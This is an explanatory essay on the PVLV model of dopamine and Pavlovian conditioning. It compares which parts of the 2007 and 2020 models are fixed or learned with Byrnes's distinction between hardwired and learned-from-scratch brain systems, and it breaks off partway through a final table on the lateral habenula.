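# Hardwired and learned parts of the PVLV model of motivation, compared with the division into Steering and Learning Subsystems

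## Conditioning, dopamine and what it means for a circuit to be hardwired

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral event, such as a light, predicts something that matters to it, such as food. This learning changes when a small population of midbrain cells fires. These cells release dopamine, a chemical that changes how other neurons respond and how their connections strengthen. Early in training they fire when the food arrives, and later they fire when the light comes on. Because food excited them before any training, part of the circuit must already have been in place. They responded to the light only after training, so another part must have learned.

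O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007), in *PVLV* (pronounced "Pavlov"), described a computer model named after its two systems, Primary Value for outcomes such as the food and Learned Value for cues such as the light. Steven Byrnes, in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), divides the brain differently, into regions whose outputs are useless until experience shapes them and a mostly hardwired remainder. Both divisions separate something fixed from something learned, but "fixed" and "hardwired" have several meanings, and the two accounts do not always use the same one.

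### Cues, outcomes and the dopamine signal

Psychologists call an outcome that matters to the animal without training, such as the food or a shock, an unconditioned stimulus (US). The light starts out neutral and becomes a conditioned stimulus (CS) once the animal has learned that it predicts a US. Here the experimenter delivers the US whatever the animal does, whereas in instrumental conditioning the animal has to earn it with a response such as pressing a lever.

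Dopamine cells at rest fire about five times a second. They also produce two brief signals, a burst of extra firing and a pause in which firing drops. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the pattern in macaques in a 1997 paper that *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls a landmark. An unexpected reward, or a cue that predicted one, made the cells burst. A fully expected reward left their firing unchanged. When an expected reward did not come, they paused. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded cells responded this way.

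The reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, fits all three cases. It is positive when the reward is better than expected, zero when it arrives as predicted and negative when it is worse than expected. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, notes that a bigger error produces a bigger dopamine response, and that a late reward produces a pause when it was due and a burst when it arrives. Pauses reflect the size of the error less clearly than bursts do, because a cell that fires five times a second can slow by at most five spikes a second.

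The match has held up in many species and tasks, though not everywhere. Dopamine cells that project to different regions behave differently, and according to Dudhabhate and Costa, the prediction-error pattern is clearest in cells that project to the ventral striatum. The order in which dopamine responses develop during training can also differ from what standard prediction-error models predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, published in February 2026, dopamine responses to the cue emerged after about 25 trials with an omitted reward, whereas the dip at the omission took about 107. In standard models, the two develop together or the dip comes first. This result seems to be less of a problem for PVLV, because it assigns cue bursts and omission pauses to separate pathways, which need not learn at the same speed.

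### The delta rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of prediction error into a learning rule in 1972. Engineers had arrived at the same formula earlier and called it the delta rule. In its simplest neural form a single unit receives sensory inputs x, each through a connection of strength, or weight, w. The unit's expectation V is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. When the reward r arrives (or fails to), two calculations follow:

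δ = r − V

Δw = ε × δ × x

Here δ is the prediction error, Δw is the change in a weight, and ε is the learning rate, which scales that change. A silent input has x = 0, so its weight does not change.

Suppose one input is active when food is due (x = 1), the food is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the weight starts at zero. Four rewarded trials followed by one without food then go as follows.

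| Trial | Reward r | Expectation V | Error δ | Weight after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.47 |

If δ stands for dopamine, the burst when the food arrives shrinks from trial to trial as expectation rises, and there is a deep pause on trial 5, when the food is missing.

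The rule also explains blocking, which a theory based on pairing alone cannot. Leon Kamin trained rats on one cue until they had learned it fully, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue. With the numbers above, if a tone joined the light on a rewarded fifth trial, the expectation would already be 0.94, so the error would be 0.06 and the tone would gain a weight of only 0.03. Steinberg and colleagues later made rats learn about a blocked cue by artificially stimulating their dopamine cells, which is good evidence that dopamine can act as δ in a living brain rather than merely accompany it.

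The delta rule cannot produce the burst at the light. There is no food yet when the light comes on, so r is zero and the unit has no error from which to learn an expectation. If it did acquire one, the rule would train it back to zero. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's temporal-difference method solves this problem by predicting future rewards as well as present ones at each moment, so that the error can move back from the food to the light. O'Reilly and colleagues instead kept the delta rule for the food and added a separate learning system for the light.

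### The structures involved

The dopamine cells lie in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Four other structures act on them and come up again below.

The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst and other bodily needs. Certain cells in its lateral part promote eating, and *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, a 2025 review, describes how they also raise dopamine release by inhibiting inhibitory cells in the ventral tegmental area. The amygdala is a cluster of a dozen or so nuclei. Its basolateral part links cues to particular USs, while its central part weighs the evidence for a coming US and can make dopamine cells burst. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, contains cells that inhibit dopamine cells directly and so can cancel the burst for an expected reward. The lateral habenula is a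 small structure whose cells fire faster when things go badly, which makes dopamine cells pause through a relay of inhibitory cells. These roles follow *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020), which presents the much larger second-generation PVLV model.

### Four meanings of "hardwired"

People use "hardwired" for several different things. In the one-unit example, it can mean the reward r, which comes from outside the unit, or the learning rule, which stays the same on every trial while the weight changes. In a full model it can also mean connections with constant weights, and in a real animal it can mean the genome.

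O'Reilly and colleagues write of "the value implicitly hardwired into a primary reward", and in their equations that value is r, a number that the modeller provides. The modeller also supplies the rewards in the larger 2020 model, which has one input layer for rewards and one for punishments, with room for four kinds of each. A typical trial lasts five steps of 100 milliseconds, and the modeller switches on the light at the second step and the food at the fourth. The food signal is a supplied input, and the model does not simulate taste or anything else that would produce it.

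A supplied input can even replace something that the animal learns. The 2020 model has another input layer whose activity changes step by step between light and food, signaling to the ventral striatum when the food is due. Mollick and colleagues think that in the brain this signal is in the orbital frontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, and that the ventral striatum learns to trigger it. They supply the signal directly because the cortex is outside the scope of their model.

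A *fixed connection* is one whose weight stays the same when the simulation updates other weights at the end of each time step. The connection from the food input to the amygdala cells that represent food is fixed. Mollick and colleagues call such connections "nonlearning". Anyone can verify this label by inspecting the model, but it applies only to the model.

A circuit can also be hardwired in the sense that it learns by a *fixed rule*. In the worked example, the weight rose from zero to 0.94 under a formula that never changed. It is correct to call that unit hardwired, because of how it learns, or learned, because of what it now expects. By Byrnes's definition, a brain region that learns from scratch still has an innate learning algorithm, an innate large-scale wiring plan and innate settings such as learning rates. He adds that 50,000 parts of the cortex could run 50,000 wildly different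 learning algorithms and the cortex would still count as learning from scratch.

Finally, an *innate trait* is one that the genome specifies and the animal doesn't have to learn from experience. Showing that a trait is innate requires evidence about how it develops, which is hard to get. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old infant has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and that learning may begin in the womb. Innate traits can also change with experience. Byrnes cites a circuit in the rat hypothalamus that raises the animal's baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous salt shortages. Experience adjusts the strength of this appetite, but the rat did not have to learn that salt is worth having.

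A connection can be fixed without being an innate trait, and PVLV contains a good example. In the 2020 model, the basolateral amygdala sends fixed, one-to-one connections to the ventral striatum, so amygdala cells for food connect with striatal cells for food, and likewise for water. Once a light has come to predict food, these connections confine learning in the striatum to the food cells. Mollick and colleagues use the word "hard-wired" for the matching pattern they suppose exists in the brain, and they say that "limited circumstantial evidence" supports it. The evidence is that some cells in each structure respond only to particular unconditioned stimuli, and that the projection between the structures is orderly, with neighbouring cells tending to send their fibres to neighbouring places.

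Both observations would hold if the genome matched food cells to food cells. They would hold equally well if the genome laid down a rough, orderly projection and early meals then strengthened the links between cells that happened to be active together. Recordings from an animal whose wiring has already settled cannot show which of these happened. The trained animal behaves the same either way, so the distinction does not matter for the simulation. It is crucial, however, to any claim about what evolution put into the brain, and the model's code cannot settle it.

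### Who needs the distinction

A dopamine model's predictions about the effects of brain damage depend on where the model places learning. The first PVLV model placed learning about a light paired with food in the central amygdala. Learning about a second cue paired only with the light (second-order conditioning) required the basolateral amygdala. Basolateral damage should therefore spare learning about the light, while central damage should abolish it, and O'Reilly and colleagues could point to lesion studies that found such a split. The temporal-difference method is a single mechanism with no specified anatomy, so it doesn't predict the split. PVLV's prediction can be tested without knowing whether the connections that stay constant in the model came from the genome or from the animal's first weeks.

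The division between hardwired and learned parts matters to people who ask what it would take to build brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). An artificial system with a similar learning algorithm might learn whatever the brain learns within a lifetime, but a designer would have to write by hand whatever the genome specifies, or some substitute for it. Byrnes sees a further difficulty on the learned side. If a programmer wants an AGI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease, the concept of curing Alzheimer's will be somewhere inside a huge learned structure that is hard to interpret, so it is not straightforward to write code that refers to it. Neuroscientists have also taken an interest in the division. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk, presents it as a way of thinking about how the brain trains itself. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many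 specific training objectives into the brain.

PVLV belongs to the first of these projects. O'Reilly and colleagues proposed it to explain when dopamine cells fire, as an alternative to the temporal-difference method, and Mollick and colleagues extended it to punishment, the loss of learned responses and several kinds of reward. For that purpose, a constant weight is a simplification that is justified if the simulated bursts and pauses in dopamine firing match the recorded ones. Anyone who wants a list of the brain's innate parts from PVLV has to infer it from the model's connections and then check each entry against evidence about development.

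## The first versions of PVLV and the two meanings of primary value

In the 2007 model, the Primary Value (PV) system acts when food arrives or is due, and the Learned Value (LV) system acts when a cue such as the light comes on. Each system has an excitatory component, which makes dopamine cells fire, and an inhibitory component, which opposes it. O'Reilly and colleagues label the four components PVe, PVi, LVe and LVi.

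| Component | Input | What it learns | Effect on dopamine cells | Proposed brain site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVe | The food | Nothing | A burst when food arrives | Lateral hypothalamus |
| PVi | Sensory and timing signals | How much food to expect at this moment | Cancels the food burst; causes a pause if the food is missing | Patch cells of the ventral striatum |
| LVe | Sensory signals, with the food as teacher | Which cues go with food | A burst when the cue comes on | Central amygdala |
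| LVi | The same as LVe | The same, but much more slowly | Partly cancels the burst to a familiar cue | Patch cells of the ventral striatum |

### The four components and their equations

PVe is another name for the reward r, so it has no learning rule. The simulations use 1 for reward, 0 for punishment and 0.5 for neither, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with 1 for food and 0 for no food. O'Reilly and colleagues placed PVe in the lateral hypothalamus because cells there keep responding to food even when it comes repeatedly, and because those cells excite dopamine cells, partly through a relay in the brainstem.

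PVi follows the delta rule from the one-unit example, with PVe in place of r and PVi in place of V:

PVi: Δw = ε × (PVe − PVi) × x, at every time step

Because this calculation runs at every time step, PVi needs an input that marks the time. The light stays on until the food comes. If it were the only input, its weight would rise when the food arrived and fall at every step before that. The simulations therefore include timing units that switch on one after another once the light appears. The weight from the unit that is active when the food arrives increases, so PVi becomes active only at that step.

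The patch cells that O'Reilly and colleagues assign to PVi are named for the patches they form in the dorsal (upper) striatum, where they inhibit dopamine cells directly. The ventral striatum contains similar cells, and some of its cells become increasingly active as an expected reward approaches. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2010) revised the model and reviewed the biology behind it in *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning*. They call the case for this site "compelling, but still somewhat circumstantial". Nobody had yet shown that the cells with rising activity, the patch-like cells and the cells that inhibit dopamine neurons were the same cells.

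LVe also uses a delta rule, but learns only at certain moments:

LVe: Δw = ε × (PVe − LVe) × x, if PVe > θ or PVi > θ; otherwise Δw = 0

O'Reilly and colleagues use the threshold θ to test whether food is present or strongly expected, and they call this test the PV filter. Because of the filter, LVe learns nothing when the light comes on, which avoids the unlearning that made the plain delta rule fail. When the food arrives, LVe learns about whatever inputs are active then, including the light. The filter also lets LVe learn when food is due but does not come, so that the response to the light can fade if the food stops.

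LVi learns by the same rule as LVe, but its learning rate is 0.001 instead of 0.05, so it tracks a cue's value over a long period. If the cue's value falls, LVe drops first, and LVe minus LVi can turn negative. LVi learned too slowly to affect any of the conditioning results in the 2007 paper. O'Reilly and colleagues included it because it mattered in their larger model of working memory.

The PV filter has a further job, which is to determine which system sets the dopamine signal:

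Dopamine: δ = PVe − PVi, if PVe > θ or PVi > θ; otherwise δ = LVe − LVi

This is the rule in the main text, but the simulations used a variant that worked slightly better. In the variant, LVe − LVi always contributes, and the filter only determines whether to add PVe − PVi. The two rules usually give similar results because LVe's response habituates soon after a cue comes on, so it adds little when the food arrives.

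### From the first trial to the end of training

Suppose the light comes on at step 1 and stays on until food arrives at step 3. In this simplified example, LVe receives only the light, PVi receives only the timing unit for step 3, and LVi is left out. The learning rate is 0.5 for LVe and 0.25 for PVi, and the threshold is 0.2. These rates are far higher than the model's, so ten trials are enough to complete training.

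| Trial | Burst at the light (LVe) | Expectation at step 3 (PVi) | Burst at the food (PVe − PVi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

On trial 1 the light has no effect. The food passes the filter and produces a full burst, and both LVe and PVi learn from it. On trial 2 the light also produces a burst. No food is present or expected at step 1, so the filter is off and LVe sets the signal. By trial 10 the burst has moved almost entirely from the food to the light, without ever appearing at step 2. For several trials in between, both events produce a burst. Real dopamine cells also respond to both events for a period, which Hazy and colleagues estimate lasts hundreds of trials.

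If the food stops on trial 11, PVi is 0.94 and PVe is 0, so dopamine falls by 0.94 at step 3. PVi alone is high enough to pass the filter, so LVe begins to unlearn. It can do so for six trials before PVi drops below the threshold, and by then the burst at the light has shrunk to about 0.02. If the two learning rates were swapped, PVi would cross the threshold after three trials and LVe would stop unlearning at about 0.40, so the light would permanently produce a burst. O'Reilly and colleagues mention this problem and give LVe a slightly faster learning rate than PVi to avoid it.

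### Primary does not mean hardwired

The "primary" in Primary Value refers to primary reward, another term for a US such as food. It doesn't mean that the whole system is unlearned, though the contrast with the name Learned Value may suggest that. In these papers, "primary value" can mean either the value of the food itself (PVe), which the modeller supplies, or the whole PV system, which includes PVi. PVi is learned, just as LVe is. In the example, it started at zero and reached 0.92 by trial 10. Hazy and colleagues describe the learned ability to cancel the food burst as "the central mechanism underlying the PV (primary value) system".

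PV governs dopamine when the outcome arrives or is due, and LV governs it when the cue appears. The division between hardwired and learned parts falls within the PV system, because PVe is hardwired and the other three components are learned. If every learning rate were set to zero, the model would still produce a dopamine burst at each delivery of food, but that burst would never shrink, the light would never cause one, and a missing meal would never cause a pause.

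Like PVe, the PV filter, the learning rates and the fact that LVe excites dopamine cells while PVi inhibits them are built into the model. Hazy and colleagues suppose that the brain's connections onto dopamine cells are "relatively fixed", but they leave open whether these are hardwired during development, learned early in life or both. They also think that food and other outcomes of lasting importance have "a kind of innate hardwiring" to particular amygdala cells. Some central amygdala cells respond to food at the start of conditioning and only later to the light. If that early response is innate, the LV system in a real brain also has an unlearned part, although the 2007 diagram shows LVe as a component that learns.

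In the equations, the teaching signal for LVe is PVe, whereas in most accounts of conditioning it is dopamine. Hazy and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that dopamine probably helps to train the central amygdala in real animals. The amygdala receives many dopamine fibres, and blocking dopamine there impairs learning. But if dopamine does help, something must stop the burst at the light from strengthening the connections that caused it. They suggest that a cue's input must be active for some minimum time before dopamine can strengthen it, and that the burst comes too soon after the light. This would fit the finding that a cue must usually precede the outcome by a short interval, perhaps 200 milliseconds, for conditioning to work. They had no direct test of the idea in the amygdala.

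### Why two systems instead of one

Temporal-difference (TD) learning explains both bursts with a single error:

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V is the future reward expected from a given moment, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. In the simplest version, TD(0), the first trial gives value only to the moment just before the food. The next trial gives value to the moment before that, and so on. If the light comes ten steps before the food, it takes about ten trials for any value to reach the light, however fast the system learns.

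Hazy and colleagues say that computational considerations first inspired PVLV and that the detailed match to biology came later. They needed a learning signal for a model of working memory, where the events between a cue and its reward came in random order and took varying amounts of time. This makes a chain of predictions hard to build, because its links keep changing. O'Reilly and colleagues compare this with a dog that learns what the jingle of a leash means, although its owner may turn off the television or check email before the walk. In the few experiments they found with variable delays, animals learned as well as they did with fixed delays.

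To compare the two methods, O'Reilly and colleagues simulated a cue followed by reward after a random delay of up to 3, 6 or 12 steps, with irrelevant stimuli in between. The cue stayed on throughout, and the probability of reward ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. TD(0) learned when delays were short and rewards frequent, but its burst at the cue became unreliable as delays grew and rewards became rarer. PVLV still learned reliably with delays of up to 12 steps and a 10 per cent chance of reward.

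This result counts against TD(0) more than against TD in general. A version called TD(λ) keeps a fading trace of recent inputs, so a reward can train the predictions made at several earlier moments at once. O'Reilly and colleagues left it out of the comparison, and they say that a TD model that copes with the variability might well exist. Their point that recordings had not reliably shown a burst travelling backwards from the food to the light also counts more against TD(0) than against TD in general. In 2005, Pan and colleagues reproduced the recordings with TD(λ), but only when the trace faded slowly. Others argued that a travelling burst might be hidden in noisy data. Hazy and colleagues concede that TD(λ) with long traces makes many of the same predictions as PVLV.

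The better argument for PVLV concerns cues that end before the food arrives. Animals with damage to the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex can still learn about a light that stays on until the food comes, but they have trouble if there is a gap between the two. PVLV can learn about a light only if some representation of it is active when the food arrives, so it needs a memory system only when there is a gap. TD(λ) uses the same trace in both cases. If that trace depended on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, damage there should also impair learning with a continuous light, since TD needs long traces to fit those recordings too.

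The drawback of this simplicity is that PVLV assumes its timing signal instead of explaining it. *Timing and expectation of reward*, a 2014 paper with a rival model, objects that PVLV relies on a signal that ramps up from the cue to the reward, with no account of how the ramp would adjust to different delays. It adds that if food arrived early, PVi would already be partly active and would weaken the burst. These objections apply to the ramp in the PVLV papers' biological account, but not to the 2007 simulation, which uses a separate timing unit for each step. It is still unclear where the brain would get such units. The cerebellum was the favoured candidate, but Hazy and colleagues knew of no direct connection from it to the striatum.

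In March 2026, *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* still called TD "a leading theory" of how animals acquire estimates of value, even though the paper challenges the view that dopamine affects conditioned behaviour only through learning.

### Second-order conditioning and the amygdala

In second-order conditioning, a tone predicts only the light. TD needs no extra mechanism to learn this, because the burst at the light trains the response to the tone just as food trained the response to the light. In PVLV, the burst at the light cannot train LVe, since the filter is off at that moment. O'Reilly and colleagues wanted this restriction because, if the burst could strengthen the connections that produced it, they would grow to their maximum and the animal could never unlearn its response to the light. Learning about the tone must therefore happen outside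 the core model, in the cortex or the basolateral amygdala.

The lesion evidence they cite comes from Hatfield, Han and colleagues (1996), *Neurotoxic Lesions of Basolateral, But Not Central, Amygdala Interfere with Pavlovian Second-Order Conditioning*. Damage to the basolateral amygdala disrupted second-order conditioning, but damage to the central amygdala did not. Basolateral damage also leaves many simple forms of food conditioning intact, such as learning to approach the food dispenser when a cue comes on. This is good evidence that first- and second-order conditioning use partly different circuits, at least for food. The separation is much less clear in fear conditioning, because interfering with the basolateral amygdala also impairs learning about a cue paired directly with a shock.

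The result fits less well with the 2007 simulation of second-order conditioning. In that simulation, the light activates LVe, which causes a dopamine burst that strengthens a link in the cortex between tone and light. Destroying the central amygdala should remove LVe and therefore the burst, yet Hatfield and colleagues found that second-order conditioning survived. Hazy and colleagues later suggested that second-order conditioning may not depend mainly on dopamine bursts. That would remove the conflict, but would also mean that the core model does not explain second-order conditioning.

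The simulation also differs from animals in what it learns. In the simulation, the tone calls up a representation of the light, so unlearning the light should weaken the response to the tone. In a 1972 experiment that O'Reilly and colleagues cite, unlearning the light usually did not affect the response to the tone. *On the origin of the reward function* (December 2025) describes a related experiment by Rescorla, in which animals stopped responding to the first cue after the food lost its value, for instance because they were full, but kept responding to the second. The tone seems to have become linked to the response itself. O'Reilly and colleagues knew that their simulation covered the less typical case, and explained that their simple model had no good way to represent conditioned responses.

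PVLV also predicts that conditioning beyond the second order should be weak or absent, whereas TD treats every order alike. O'Reilly and colleagues found no published demonstration of third-order conditioning and two sources that described it as weak or nonexistent. This favours PVLV only slightly, since few people may have looked for it.

### What the 2010 review added

The 2010 review gives a more exact account of what the central amygdala contributes to behaviour. A rat rears up when a new light comes on, stops after several exposures, and starts again if the light begins to predict food. Rats with central amygdala damage rear at first and habituate normally, but they do not start rearing again when the light predicts food. Damage after training does not remove the response. Other responses, such as approaching the food cup, develop normally in the damaged rats. Hazy and colleagues attribute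 the difference to timing. A dopamine burst when the food arrives can reinforce what the rat does at the food cup, but rearing happens when the light comes on, so only a burst at that moment can reinforce it. Damage to the central amygdala should therefore prevent only some kinds of learning about the light.

The same reasoning explains an exception to blocking. Tomie (1981) trained pigeons with a green light followed by food, which makes pigeons peck at the light. He then added a white line on top of it. When the birds saw the line alone, they pecked at it from the first trials, although by Kamin's result they should have learned almost nothing about it. In PVLV, training cancels the burst at the food but leaves most of the burst at the green light. That remaining burst could still reinforce pecking at whatever was in front of the bird, including the line.

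The review also changed how the model works. In the 2007 version, connections into LVe weakened after use, so that a cue produced only a brief dopamine burst. But central amygdala cells keep firing for as long as the cue lasts, and the weakening made it harder for the model to distinguish cues. Hazy and colleagues instead limited the burst downstream, by making dopamine depend on how much the PV or LV signal has changed since the previous step. They also proposed that the pauses in dopamine firing when expected food doesn't arrive depend on the lateral habenula, with the ventral striatum still supplying the expectation.

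Finally, they added a component called novelty value (NV), which makes dopamine cells burst at any new stimulus. For visual stimuli they placed it in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure with direct connections to dopamine cells. It learns by a rule with no reward in it:

NV: Δw = −ε × NV × x

NV starts at 1 and falls with each exposure. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would be about 0.35 after ten exposures. If the stimulus predicts food, LVe comes to drive the burst as NV fades. In the working-memory model, the early burst makes the system more likely to keep a new stimulus in memory in case it proves useful. NV fits neither of the original categories, because a new light has this value before any food has followed it, and learning only reduces it.

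## What the 2020 model fixes in advance, including the lateral habenula

The 2007 model had one component that never learned, the food signal PVe. The 2020 model has 27 groups of units and learns only where signals about cues, surroundings and timing enter the amygdala and the ventral striatum. Mollick and colleagues set everything else by hand: which outcomes matter, how the regions connect, which dopamine signal strengthens which cells, and how the lateral habenula adds up its inputs. They have good evidence for some of these choices and call others speculative.

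### Outcomes, cues and time

Earlier versions of PVLV treated all reward as a single number. The 2020 model gives each of its eight outcomes (four rewards and four punishments) its own unit and pathway, so it can predict water without predicting food. In the brain, the reward signals would come from areas such as the lateral hypothalamus, and the punishment signals from areas such as the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem.

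Fixed connections carry these signals to the amygdala, the lateral habenula and the dopamine cells. An untrained model therefore already responds to food with a burst and to a shock with a pause. Training can give a light or a tone similar effects, but it can't create a ninth outcome. A modeller who wants one has to add the unit and its connections, which Mollick and colleagues say is easy. Each of the 12 possible cues also has its own unit, so the model never has to learn to tell cues apart.

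The model's explanation of how dopamine cells respond to early rewards depends on a timing signal that the modellers supply. In a 1998 experiment, Hollerman and Schultz gave monkeys a reward earlier than usual. Dopamine cells burst when it came, but they did not pause at the usual time. A simple prediction-error account predicts a pause, because no reward comes when the animal has learned to expect one. The model reproduces the actual result because the modellers reset its timing units as soon as the reward arrives, so the ventral striatum no longer predicts a reward at the usual time. Mollick and colleagues think that the orbital frontal cortex does the same in the brain, by clearing its memory of a goal once the animal has reached it. The idea is sensible, but the simulation can't test it because the reset is part of the input.

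### Fixed connections in the amygdala

The connections from each outcome's unit to the matching amygdala cells act as a teaching signal. When food arrives, it activates the food cells, and connections to them from any cue that was on one step earlier get stronger. A light that precedes food becomes linked to food rather than water because those cells already responded to food before the light first appeared.

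Mollick and colleagues say only that many amygdala cells seem to represent particular rewards and punishments stably "by adulthood". Their evidence includes reversal experiments, in which the experimenter swaps the meanings of two cues. The links between cues and outcomes change quickly, while the coding of the outcomes stays the same. This is good evidence that outcome coding is more stable than those links in adult animals, but not that it is innate, which Hazy and colleagues had suggested in 2010. Mollick and colleagues also acknowledge recordings from larger groups of cells, which suggest that learning in the basolateral amygdala involves overlapping patterns across many cells. Assigning one set of cells to food and another to water is therefore a simplification.

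Each outcome also has amygdala cells that learn when it fails to occur. These cells are harder to train because nothing happens at the moment they should learn, and countless other things also fail to happen then. The model solves this with another fixed connection, through which cells that predict food send a permissive signal to the matching "no food" cells. The "no food" cells can learn only while that signal is on, so a missing meal changes the model's expectations about food but not about water.

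The central amygdala then performs a fixed calculation. For each outcome, it subtracts the evidence against from the evidence for, so 0.8 for food and 0.3 against gives 0.5. It adds the results for the four rewards and sends the total towards the dopamine cells. It also does this subtraction for punishments, but those results have no route to the dopamine cells. The amygdala in this model can therefore cause dopamine bursts but not pauses. Mollick and colleagues chose this partly because they knew of no direct projection from the amygdala to the lateral habenula, which they think is responsible for all pauses.

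### From the amygdala to the ventral striatum

The model also fixes the one-to-one connections from the basolateral amygdala to the ventral striatum, though the evidence for them is limited and circumstantial. Mollick and colleagues made these connections modulatory, so their signals change how striatal cells respond and learn without making them fire.

The amygdala's signal to the patch cells is modulatory because these cells have to become active when the food is due, which may be some time after the light comes on. An ordinary excitatory signal would make them fire as soon as the light appeared. The modulatory signal also gets learning started. A patch cell's weights normally change in proportion to its own activity, but an untrained cell has no activity, so it would never learn. At first, the weights change in proportion to the amygdala signal instead. Once the cell's own response is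 larger than that signal, they change in proportion to the response.

This has some biological support. In 1998, Floresco and colleagues found that input from the basolateral amygdala can release dopamine in the ventral striatum even when the dopamine cells' own fibres are not firing. This input therefore probably does more than excite its target. However, the finding concerns the projection as a whole, so it doesn't show that food cells connect to food cells.

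Mollick and colleagues propose a more direct test using specific Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a cue for food makes an animal work harder at an action that earns food. If the matching is real, silencing the food cells in the basolateral amygdala should weaken this effect for food cues but not for water cues. They again limit the prediction to connections that exist "by adulthood".

### A relay that passes on only increases

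The central amygdala's output reaches the dopamine cells through a brainstem structure called the pedunculopontine tegmental nucleus (PPTg). In the model, the PPTg passes on any increase in its input from one step to the next and ignores any decrease.

If the amygdala's output over five steps is 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the PPTg's output is 0, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. The dopamine cells burst when the light comes on, then return to their resting rate even though the amygdala stays active. If the PPTg also passed on decreases, its last value would be −0.8, and dopamine would fall when the food ended. That fall would undo some of what the model had learned when the food arrived.

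The brain needs a mechanism like this, because sustained activity in the basolateral amygdala doesn't seem to keep dopamine cells bursting. It is less certain that the PPTg provides it. Some PPTg cells respond to rewards and others to the cues that predict them, so other researchers have suggested that the PPTg calculates the prediction error itself. Mollick and colleagues built what they call a "nonlearning version" of this idea, in which the amygdala does the learning.

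Recordings from monkeys fit the model's rule only loosely. According to *A Neural Correlate of Predicted and Actual Reward-Value Information*, most PPTg cells became more active and stayed that way during an eye-movement task. The rise began before the cue that signalled the size of the reward, and in some cells it was larger when the monkeys were performing well. These cells carry sustained signals about motivation, whereas the model's PPTg falls silent as soon as its input stops rising. The model could still be right about the signal that reaches the dopamine cells, but its rule leaves out much of what PPTg cells do.

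### Which cells learn from bursts and which from pauses

Dopamine acts on cells through two main families of receptor, D1 and D2. In the model, a burst of dopamine strengthens recently active connections onto D1 cells, and a pause strengthens those onto D2 cells. Mollick and colleagues assign each group of cells to one family or the other before training begins.

| What the cells learn | Receptor | Dopamine signal that strengthens their connections |
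|---|---|---|
| A reward is coming | D1 | Burst |
| An expected reward is not coming | D2 | Pause |
| A punishment is coming | D2 | Pause |
| An expected punishment is not coming | D1 | Burst |

The assignment follows from the fixed effects of the outcomes. Food causes a burst and a shock causes a pause, so cells that learn to predict food must be able to learn from bursts, and cells that learn to predict shocks must be able to learn from pauses. The same four types appear in the amygdala and among both the patch and the matrix cells of the ventral striatum, so there are eight types of striatal cell.

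Drug experiments in the amygdala fit three of the four rows. Blocking D2 receptors impaired fear learning. Blocking D1 receptors prevented animals from unlearning fear and, in another experiment, weakened a cocaine cue's ability to bring back drug-seeking. But a drug that blocks D1 receptors acts on every cell in the area that has them. These results show that each receptor matters for the kind of learning the model assigns to it, but they don't show that separate groups of cells exist with their roles already assigned.

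Mollick and colleagues describe the evidence for the scheme in the amygdala as considerable but circumstantial, and "not yet direct". They say that the division of the ventral striatum into eight types "remains speculative". In the basolateral amygdala, cells with different responses are mostly mixed together, and the opposing groups are partly an assumption carried over from the central amygdala, where the evidence for them is clearer.

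### How the lateral habenula adds up its inputs

Cells in the lateral habenula fire about 20 to 30 times a second at rest. Good outcomes lower this rate and bad ones raise it. The model combines the habenula and its inhibitory relay to the dopamine cells, the rostromedial tegmental nucleus, in one unit. The unit's activity runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as the resting rate.

Six kinds of signal reach this unit. Two come straight from the outcomes, and the other four depend on learning in the ventral striatum.

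| Signal | Effect on the habenula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment arrives | Raises activity | Supplied input |
| Reward arrives | Lowers activity | Supplied input |
| Cue for punishment comes on | Raises activity | Learned by matrix cells |
| Cue for reward comes on | Lowers activity | Learned by matrix cells |
| Reward is due | Raises activity | Learned by patch cells |
| Punishment is due | Lowers activity | Learned by patch cells |

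An expected reward raises activity in the lateral habenula, a structure that responds to bad outcomes, because the expectation has to offset the effect of the reward itself. The two cancel if the reward comes, but if it doesn't, the expectation acts alone and dopamine falls.

The appendix of the paper gives the rule for combining these signals. In simplified notation it is:

Good = the larger of (reward, reward-cue signal)

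Bad = the larger of (punishment, punishment-cue signal)

H = g × (Bad − Good + E⁺ − E⁻)

H is the habenula's activity and g is an overall gain, set to 1 in the example below. E⁺ is the expectation of reward and E⁻ the expectation of punishment, each already multiplied by its own gain. Taking the larger of two signals, instead of their sum, keeps the model from counting the same event twice. The full rule also treats a cue that has come to predict the absence of a reward as bad, even though no punishment follows it.

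This rule does not change with training. When the habenula responds differently to the same food on trial 1 and trial 100, it is because the patch cells have learned to expect the food.

Patch cells for reward do not reach an activity of 1, even after full training, so Mollick and colleagues multiply the cells' signal to the habenula by 1.7. An expectation of about 0.59 is then enough to balance a reward of 1, because 0.59 × 1.7 is about 1.

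| Situation | Patch activity | E⁺ | Reward | Habenula activity H |
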